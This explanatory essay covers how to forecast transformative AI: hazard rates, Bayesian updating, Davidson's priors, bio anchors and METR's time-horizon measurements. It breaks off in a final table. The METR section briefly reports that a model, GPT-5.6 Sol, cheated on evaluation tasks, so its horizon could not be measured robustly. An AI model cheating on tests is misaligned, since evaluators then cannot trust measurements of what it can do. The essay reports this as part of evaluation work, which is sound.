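# How to put a probability on transformative AI by a given year, and what evidence should change a sceptic's mind

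## What does "a 50 percent chance within fifteen years" mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive, or whether it will. Some forecasters expect it within a few years, while others, looking at much the same evidence, expect decades of gradual change like the change that followed electricity or the internet. Governments and companies still have to plan, so forecasters try to put their uncertainty into numbers. A typical forecast gives transformative AI "a 50 percent chance within fifteen years", which, counted from December 2026, means by the end of 2041.

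A probability like this is a degree of belief. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson says his probabilities represent "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Two well-informed people can therefore give different numbers without either being mistaken, and even when they agree on a number, they can mean different things by it.

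### Which event?

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, compared transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and most readers seem to have taken the comparison too lightly. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly places AI that reshapes organisations, or makes mass surveillance affordable, far below Karnofsky's threshold.

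Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* distinguishes AGI, which refers to what a system can do, from transformative AI, which refers to its effect on the world. Definitions of AGI vary. Davidson also requires that the software cost no more than a human doing the same work, and he allows a collection of narrower programs to qualify together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts, some of which compare AI with a typical worker and others with the best human experts.

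Some people would say that a forecast of "AGI by 2041" with no definition attached has already come true. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the meaning of the term has slipped.

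Some writers avoid this difficulty by using the term "strong AGI", which is central to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that two opposed camps wrote together. One camp had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then radically transforms the world. The other, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. Both camps use strong AGI to mean something like "humans in the cloud", systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that if people developed and deployed such systems within a decade, the result would not be normal. This definition therefore closes much of the gap between capability and effect, and the camps mainly disagree about whether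 anyone can build such systems soon. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, partly because they regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, which no laboratory could produce by scaling alone.

With weaker definitions the gap remains, and it can be very wide. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, among others, about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They told respondents that the scenario described capabilities, not adoption, and that a capability counted only if AI could match human cost and reliability. The average economist gave this scenario a 14 percent chance.

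The probability also depends on whether the event is defined by AI capability or by its economic effects. Even in the rapid world, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by only 3.5 percent a year in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives an 80 percent interval of 1 to 7 percent around that figure. If a tenth of the probability lies above 7 percent, the chance of both rapid capability by 2030 and growth above 7 percent in 2050 is a tenth of 14 percent, or 1.4 percent. This rough estimate ignores other routes to fast growth, but it is ten times lower than the probability of rapid capability alone, with no change in the economists' beliefs. Growth of 7 percent would still be well below the tenfold acceleration that, according to Sarma and colleagues, modellers often use as a measure of transformative AI.

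Karger and colleagues also found that experts differ more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast capabilities will advance. A definition in terms of effects therefore brings in the very thing experts disagree about most. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, then firms and people put it to use, and only later do productivity or labour markets measurably change. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. (How long the last stage takes, and what growth figure would count, are questions for economics.)

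Not every gap between two dates has this explanation, though. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, but reached 50 percent only in 2116 for machines that could take over every *occupation*. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly read the later date as requiring economic deployment, when both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events ought to arrive close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ by 69 years, but suspect that wording explains much of the gap. The answers also depended on how they asked for the date. Respondents asked for the year by which the tasks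 milestone had a 50 percent chance of being reached put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed future years put the same point 34 years away. On that evidence, a forecast of "a 50 percent chance within fifteen years" could easily have been thirty years if the question had been asked differently.

### The curve behind the number

Once the event is defined, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year it arrives. The most useful way to draw it is as a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the event has happened by each future year. The curve can never fall, but it may level off below 100 percent because the event may never happen. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on the curve, fitted a smooth curve to them and averaged the results. Their average curve for the tasks question passes 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in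 2047.

The year in which the curve crosses 50 percent is the median year. "A 50 percent chance within fifteen years" fixes that one point and leaves the rest of the curve open. Nor does a median mean "this is when it will happen". When *AI 2027* came out, the medians of three of the people who wrote it were 2028, 2031 and 2031, as they explain in the Asterisk essay, so every one of those medians fell after the year in the title. (Whether 50 percent is the right line for action is a different matter, since people insure against far less likely events.)

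What shapes the curve is the hazard rate: the chance of arrival in a given year, if arrival has not happened before. With the same hazard *h* every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without arrival is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and so

probability of arrival within *n* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. A 50 percent chance within fifteen years then means a chance of about 4.5 percent each year, and a 21 percent chance that it arrives within the first five years.

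Another forecaster may think the yearly chance is small now but rising, because the supply of money, computing power and researchers is still growing. Their hazard might be 1.9 percent a year for the first five years, 3.8 percent for the next five and 7.7 percent for the last five. The cumulative probability also reaches 50 percent in year fifteen.

| Years from now | Constant hazard of 4.5% | Hazard that doubles every five years |
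|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 9% |
| 10 | 37% | 25% |
| 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 60% | 78% |

These two people would seem to agree in conversation, but the first gives transformative AI a better than one in five chance of arriving by the end of 2031, and the second gives it less than one in ten. They should also look for different early signs. A constant hazard suits someone who thinks the missing piece is an insight that could come in any year, perhaps with little warning, while a rising hazard suits someone who expects a visible build-up. The second person should start to doubt the forecast if the build-up stalls. Asking each of them for a second probability, such as the chance within five years, would reveal the difference.

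The two forecasts also change differently as time passes. Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2031. With a constant hazard, the first forecaster still gives a 50 percent chance within fifteen years, so the median moves to 2046 and will remain fifteen years away for as long as transformative AI does not arrive. The second forecaster is past the low-hazard years and, if the doubling continues, now gives about a 76 percent chance within the next fifteen years. The second forecaster's median has moved only about seven months later, into 2042, and is now much closer than it was.

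Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon", a tendency to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when the forecast is made, though they note that the finding rests on limited data. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard in good faith will produce the same pattern, so a receding date, though often mocked, is not by itself a sign of careless thinking. It does mean that the forecaster has seen nothing in the meantime to raise the hazard. In practice, nobody knows the hazard. Epoch AI, a research group, explains Davidson's model as a sequence of yearly trials, each with the same chance of success. Davidson treats that chance as unknown, so every failed year lowers his estimate of it. With no other evidence, the median date would move back by more than a year for each year that passed.

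Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, have lately done the opposite. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the site's median for the first general AI system as 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. The expected wait fell from 33 years to 8. Less than four years of that 25-year drop came from time passing, and the rest came from forecasters changing their minds. Sarma and colleagues still put the median at about 2033 in early 2026, when it was seven years away. On any unchanged probability curve, a year without arrival pushes the median slightly later, so a median that stays at the same year implies a slight shift towards the view of the optimist (someone who expects transformative AI soon, whether or not they welcome it).

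### Assuming that nobody slows down

A forecast should also state what it assumes people will do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will more likely than not arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In the same post they call for a pause or a substantial slowing of development. This is consistent with their forecast, but a reader who drops the condition will misreport what they believe. Grace and colleagues included a related assumption in their question about tasks, which asked respondents to suppose that science continues without major disruption. Their question about occupations did not include this assumption.

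Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 50 percent chance within fifteen years if nobody deliberately slows development, and 20 percent if somebody does. With a 30 percent chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50 plus 0.3 × 20, or 41 percent. The forecaster could honestly report either 50 or 41 percent, depending on whether the question assumes no slowdown. A deliberate slowdown is a real possibility. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, lists reports from 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model and that OpenAI had endorsed a slower pace without committing to anything concrete.

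The condition also affects how to interpret evidence. If governments halt development in 2030 and transformative AI has not arrived by 2041, the conditional forecast has not failed, because its condition was not met. An alarming demonstration of what AI can do may raise the conditional probability but also make a slowdown more likely, leaving the overall probability almost unchanged.

### How evidence moves the number

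The rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes's rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1 and 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Davidson has a small example with two rival models, in which the evidence has a probability of 50 percent on one and 25 percent on the other. The ratio is 2. Somebody who began at even odds between the models moves to 2 to 1, or 67 percent, in favour of the first. Somebody who began at 10 percent moves from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, which is 18 percent. They have seen the same evidence and responded to it equally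 well, and they still disagree.

Applying the rule to the running example shows that years without transformative AI are only weak evidence against the forecast. Compare a sceptic, who gives transformative AI a 5 percent chance within fifteen years, with the forecaster who assumes a constant hazard. Five years without arrival have a probability of 98 percent on the sceptic's view and 79 percent on the forecaster's, a ratio of about 1.2 in the sceptic's favour. Against the forecaster with the rising hazard, who thought early arrival less likely, the ratio is less than 1.1. Even fifteen years without arrival yield a ratio of only 1.9 (95 percent against 50), which would take an onlooker from even odds to about 66 percent for the sceptic. Arrival within five years would be much stronger evidence, since it is about twelve times as probable on the constant-hazard view as on the sceptic's, but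 by then the forecast would no longer be useful. Settling the argument in time therefore requires other evidence that is more probable on one view than on the other.

Most of what makes the news fails that test. Even clear, impressive evidence is ambiguous between two views when it is about equally probable on both, so that its likelihood ratio is close to 1. In the Asterisk essay, both camps expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within a few years. Both also thought that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept a record score, and the *AI 2027* camp a failed booking, without changing their views. The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where people from both sides spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements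 about the near term and were surprised to find none.

Evidence is ambiguous only relative to a particular pair of views. Rising benchmark scores count heavily against someone who expected progress to stop in 2025, even if they don't help us choose between the optimist and the sceptic. An outcome that both sides expect can also be informative when it fails to happen. Suppose the optimist gives AI a 95 percent chance of beating some benchmark by a certain date, and the sceptic gives it 90 percent. If AI beats the benchmark, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06, and neither side needs to change its mind. If it doesn't, the odds shift by a factor of two towards the sceptic, who gave that outcome a 10 percent chance compared with the optimist's 5 percent.

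## What does history suggest before anyone looks at today's AI?

Bayes's rule requires a starting probability. One way to choose it is to ignore what AI can do today and use a base rate, which is how often comparable things have happened before. Nobody has ever built AGI, so every attempt so far has failed, and dividing successes by attempts gives zero. The same calculation would have given zero for the aeroplane in 1902, a year before the first powered flight.

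### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the reverse of this problem when he asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. He assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After *N* sunrises, the chance of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the fraction of successes.

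The simplest trial for AGI is a year of research. Most people date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so Davidson counts 64 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

The rule that gives 20 percent for 2036 starts with too high a probability. Applied in 1956, it gives a 50 percent chance of AGI within one year and 91 percent within ten, though the people at Dartmouth could have known that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The result also depends on the unit of time, which it shouldn't. The ten-year figure drops to 83 percent if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99 percent if it lasts a month. Both faults arise because Laplace's rule gives the first trial an even chance of success, however long a trial is. The 2036 estimate is too high as well, because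 the rule counts no reason for doubt except the run of failures since 1956.

### Davidson's version

Davidson published his alternative in 2021. He keeps Laplace's arithmetic but lets the forecaster make four choices:

- what counts as a trial (a calendar year, to begin with);
- the start year, before which failure tells us very little (usually 1956);
- the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success on the very first trial;
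- the number of "virtual successes", a generalisation of Laplace's imaginary success. The more of them there are, the less each failure changes the forecaster's mind.

He calls the result a "semi-informative" prior because it uses some history but nothing about how AI works or how good it has become. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI.

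The formula is short when there is one virtual success. Let *F* be one over the first-trial probability, so that a probability of 1/300 means *F* = 300. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*F* + *n*). The chance that the next year also fails is therefore (*F* + *n* − 1)/(*F* + *n*), the chance for the year after that is (*F* + *n*)/(*F* + *n* + 1), and so on. Multiply *k* of these fractions together and nearly everything cancels, which leaves (*F* + *n* − 1)/(*F* + *n* + *k* − 1) as the chance that all *k* years fail. So

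probability of AGI within the next *k* years = *k* / (*F* + *n* + *k* − 1).

For a forecast made at the end of 2026, *n* is 70, and fifteen years ahead means *k* = 15.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | By 2041, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 17% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

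Davidson's central choice for the first-trial probability is 1/300, which gives about 4 percent in either column. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the method, mistakenly reports the first-trial probability as 4 percent. Using that figure in the formula would give 14 percent for 2041.

No first-trial probability brings the last column above 18 percent. Even if success in 1956 had been almost certain, the seventy failures since would leave a chance of 15/85. To get 50 percent within fifteen years, *F* + *n* has to equal 16. Someone could reach that by starting the clock in 2012, on the view that nobody had made a serious attempt before then, and also returning to Laplace's even chance on the first trial. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, a 2012 start gives only 12 percent.

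The ceiling depends on assuming one virtual success. With a very large number of them, the yearly chance barely moves whatever happens, so the forecaster can pick any figure. But a forecaster who had held to a constant 4.5 percent a year since 1956 (the rate that gives 50 percent in fifteen years) would have given only a 4 percent chance to the seventy years without AGI that followed. Davidson prefers between half a virtual success and one. With ten, a century of failure would lower a yearly chance of 1 in 100 only to 1 in 110, which seems too small a change. So within his preferred range, a 50 percent forecast needs another kind of evidence.

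Seventy years of failure to build AGI support scepticism less than sceptics might expect. If a forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance started at 1 in 300, those failures would have lowered it only to 1 in 370. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1 percent chance by 2041 on historical grounds is relying mostly on a prior belief that it would take many centuries. That belief may be right, but it needs a separate argument.

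### Choosing the reference class

In *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson complains about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions and leave readers to find them. The key assumption here is the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes, or groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

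He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. Because all eleven succeeded, he lowers the probability they imply. The first-trial probability is 1/300 if such a field has a 25 percent chance of reaching its goal in a century, and 1/50 if it has an even chance within fifty years.

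Another class consists of technologies that changed the nature of work and society. He counts two such changes in history, allows for faster technical progress in modern times, and gets an upper limit of 1/130, since AGI can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any sort. This class is a way to quantify the common feeling that AGI is too momentous to be plausible, though two cases are very few to estimate from.

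He also looks at the high-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If there were ten, and each had a high yearly chance of success, the method would predict several technological revolutions every decade, so he keeps the first-trial probability below about 1/100. His last comparison is with notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had historically resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Of the four comparisons, this one has the best data but the weakest resemblance to AGI.

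Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He calls all these arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three in either direction, which seems fair. Dividing 1/300 by three lowers the fifteen-year forecast to about 1.5 percent, and multiplying it by three raises the forecast to 8 percent. That changes a sceptic's starting point a lot, but even the higher forecast is far below 50 percent.

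### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year in which many thousands of people worked on AI should surely count for more than one in which a dozen did. Davidson therefore tries a second definition, in which a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever devoted to AI. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI needs. A standard economic model of research also supports this choice, because in it each 1 percent increase in total effort raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage.

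To convert this into years, he compares AI with research in general. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11 percent a year over the two decades to 2019. At that pace, one year of AI research contains as many trials as two and a half ordinary years. More trials have therefore failed already, which lowers the estimate, but more are still to come, which raises it by a larger amount. His central estimate for 2036 rises from 4 to 8 percent.

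Measuring trials in computing power (compute) gives higher figures still. Each trial is a 1 percent increase in the most compute anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson uses data from image recognition to convert between compute and research. Over seven years, total research effort roughly doubled, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 44-fold, which is between five and six halvings. So he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore counts as about eleven ordinary years.

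By 2020 the largest training run used almost 10^18 times as much computation as a dollar would have bought in 1956. Davidson expected computation to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. He estimated a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if spending on the largest run also rose from about $5 million to $100 million, and about a 12 percent chance if it rose to $100 billion.

He also tries assuming that AGI will probably have arrived by the time compute reaches a certain level, which the basic formula can't accommodate. He supposes that AGI needs at least as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks (10²¹ operations, on his estimate), and that it has an 80 percent chance of arriving by the time a training run matches all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors (10⁴¹). He spreads that 80 percent evenly over the twenty powers of ten in between, so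 each gets 4 percent. This gives a 15 percent chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower spending and 29 percent with the higher. Averaging these results with those of two other rules brings his central estimate for compute to 15 percent.

His overall figure of 8 percent by 2036 mixes the three definitions equally and gives a tenth of the initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Rules lose weight in the mixture if they made early success likely and it didn't come. The same mixture gives only 20 percent by 2100. For the low end of his 2036 range, 1 percent, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, ignores compute and doubles the weight on impossibility. For the high end, 18 percent, he uses 1/100, relies mainly on effort and compute, and mostly counts from around 2000, when a machine as powerful as a brain first became affordable.

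### Is this a sensible way to think about an invention?

Some critics reject the model outright because an invention isn't equally likely to arrive in every year of the search. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however often they tried. By the late nineteenth century the materials and theory were available, and inventors produced dozens of working designs. Defenders of the model rightly point out that chance and brute force play a large part in invention. Thomas Edison, for example, tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments and could have found a good one early or late. But his search was the last short stretch of a much longer effort, and the model covers the whole effort.

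Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it hardly matters. He built versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so its chance starts near zero and rises for decades. When he holds the probability of success in the first century fixed, the 2036 figure increases from 4.2 percent with one achievement to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. He expects most other reasonable models to stay within a factor of two of his own, though he admits he hasn't proved it.

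His reply works only for a forecaster who doesn't know how many of the achievements are still missing. Suppose a sceptic can show that three independent problems remain, all unsolved since 1956. Even if Laplace's generous rule gives each a 20 percent chance of being solved by 2036, the chance of solving all three by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, since it implies that solving 997 other problems would give us no information about the last three. If one advance tends to bring others with it, the figure could be many times higher. In practice, the argument then moves from the model to AI itself and which abilities are missing.

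The choice of reference class is harder to defend. Davidson's reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. He answers that those cases call for different inputs because people pursued them for far longer, no large scientific field is now devoted to them, and some may be impossible, whereas the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. These are good reasons for treating AGI differently from alchemy, but they don't justify 1/300 in particular. The method may also count the same evidence twice. Anyone who picks a first-trial probability today already knows that decades of work have failed, and may choose a low number for that reason before the formula lowers it again.

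Another complaint is that a single probability hides how unsure the forecaster is. One forecaster may report 8 percent because she is confident in that figure, and another because he is split evenly between a theory that gives 1 percent and one that gives 15. If new evidence then favours the 15 percent theory by four to one, the first forecaster has no reason to move, but the second goes to about 12 percent. The average is enough for choosing the action with the best expected result, but people who want above all to avoid the worst outcome also need to know the spread, as does anyone trying to predict how a forecast will respond to news. Davidson's range of 1 to 18 percent is therefore more informative than his single figure of 8 percent.

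### Bringing the estimate up to date

Davidson's data end in 2020. He worked out in advance that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent, largely because less time would be left.

Spending and computing power have grown quickly since then, and it would be natural to suppose that this growth pushes the prior up a long way. It doesn't, because growth that has already happened without producing AGI counts as more failed trials. Only growth still to come adds to the chance of success. On his central assumptions, the compute formula comes to roughly

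probability of AGI = *G* / (45 + *g* + *G*),

where *g* is the number of powers of ten by which the largest training run has grown since 2020, and *G* is the number still to come in the period of the forecast. Suppose compute has grown a thousandfold since 2020 and will grow another hundred-thousandfold by 2041. The chance of AGI by 2041 is then 5/53, or about 9 percent. Without the thousandfold growth since 2020 it would have been 10 percent. Reaching 50 percent would take 48 further powers of ten, which is absurd.

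Assuming a probable upper limit on the compute required has the opposite effect, because each failure brings the limit closer. The same thousandfold growth then raises the chance of transformative AI by 2041 from 22 to 26 percent. Even so, compute would have to grow by almost ten more powers of ten within fifteen years for the chance to reach 50 percent.

Counting calendar years still gives 4 percent for 2041, and counting research effort gives about 7 percent if that effort keeps growing by 11 percent a year. A rough mixture using Davidson's weights, including his allowance for impossibility, gives between 6 and 11 percent, depending on the compute rule used. These figures are for AGI. The probability of transformative AI would be lower if AGI took years to change the world, and higher if narrower systems could do so first.

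The method deliberately leaves out what the recent growth suggests about progress in AI. Companies don't usually multiply their spending on a technology unless earlier versions of it worked, so the extra money is a sign of progress. Davidson concedes the same about the rising number of researchers. To take that into account, a forecaster has to look at what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Someone who moves from 10 percent to 50 percent is treating all such evidence together as nine times more probable if AGI is coming by 2041 than if it isn't.

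## How do forecasters turn AI trends into a date?

Forecasters who extrapolate from recent AI progress nearly all do the same thing. They choose a quantity that rises as AI improves, estimate how fast it is rising, and decide what level would count as arrival. If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the rest is arithmetic:

time until arrival = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level).

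A forecaster can turn a trend into a date by multiplying the number of doublings still needed by the time each one takes. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the required increase, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten. A forecaster who thinks that much is needed, and sees a doubling every year, expects transformative AI in about ten years. An error in the required level changes the date fairly little, because setting it twice too high adds only one doubling, whereas an error in the doubling time affects all ten.

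### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known early forecast of this kind for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She measured progress in "effective compute", the computation available for training an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ operations. To estimate how much transformative AI would require, she averaged several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and one from all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors. Her median date for transformative AI was in the 2050s.

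That now looks late to most people in the field. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's inputs and found that she was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. She didn't account for training runs getting longer, but her serious mistake was about algorithms. She expected them to become some 30 percent more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. She had started mainly from one study of image recognition and lowered the estimate because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined problem would be unusually fast. But image recognition was already an easy problem for AI, with few large efficiency gains left to find, and algorithms at the frontier improved much faster.

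Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold growth in Cotra's forecast. Closing a gap of twelve powers of ten, about the size of the one in her model, would take 22 years at her rate and less than 12 at the faster rate. In 2023 Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up research, with a median date of 2043. When John Crox later replaced its growth rates with observed ones, the median moved to 2030.

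*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that the hard part was always estimating how much compute AGI requires, and that biology didn't supply the answer. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, praised the model but replaced its anchors with his own estimates. Alexander thinks the extreme anchors cancel out and leave something close to the most plausible one, though he can't tell whether this was good design or luck. The objection still stands, because events since 2020 have tested Cotra's growth rates but not her estimate of the compute AGI requires. She also used single values for the growth rates rather than ranges, which is partly why her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

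### METR's time horizon

Many forecasters now extrapolate what AI can do instead of how much computation goes into it. Their favourite measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each of them self-contained and with a result that a program can check. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the remaining tasks it uses estimates. It then has an AI agent (a model with tools for running code and the like) attempt each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which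 the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80 percent.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. On a curve through those two points, GPT-5 would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. But for a job in which mistakes are expensive, 99 percent may be closer to what an employer wants.

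The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and agents usually finish several times faster. The AI's chance of success at that length is about even overall, but it varies widely from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

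In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the task set, increasing it from 170 tasks to 228. The new set includes 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The new tasks raised the estimate of GPT-5's 50 percent horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

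| Models released since | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of starting year matters more here than the choice of tasks. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early 2026 post by a forecaster at METR, reports that the pace since 2019 implied a 50 percent horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, the forecaster thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its measurements in February, already had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

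By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. In June METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest figure is more than four doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

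METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. The models did worse where the work called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

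### From a horizon to a date

Suppose that the best AI in April 2026 had a three-hour horizon at 80 percent success, and that automating software engineering requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to grow 667-fold, which takes 9.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the total is 37.5 months, which gives a date of mid-2029. A more cautious forecaster might require three working years and expect a doubling every 5.5 months. That takes 11 doublings, or 60 months, which gives a date of spring 2031.

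Most of the difference comes from the doubling time. Lengthening it from 4 to 5.5 months adds 14 months, even if the required horizon stays at one year. Tripling the required horizon adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster pace.

Both dates depend on the doubling time staying the same. Some forecasters expect it to shrink, so that the horizon grows faster than exponentially. One argument is that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point if such an AI is ever to arrive. Another argument is that AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

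| First doubling | Required horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 working year | mid-2029 | spring 2028 |
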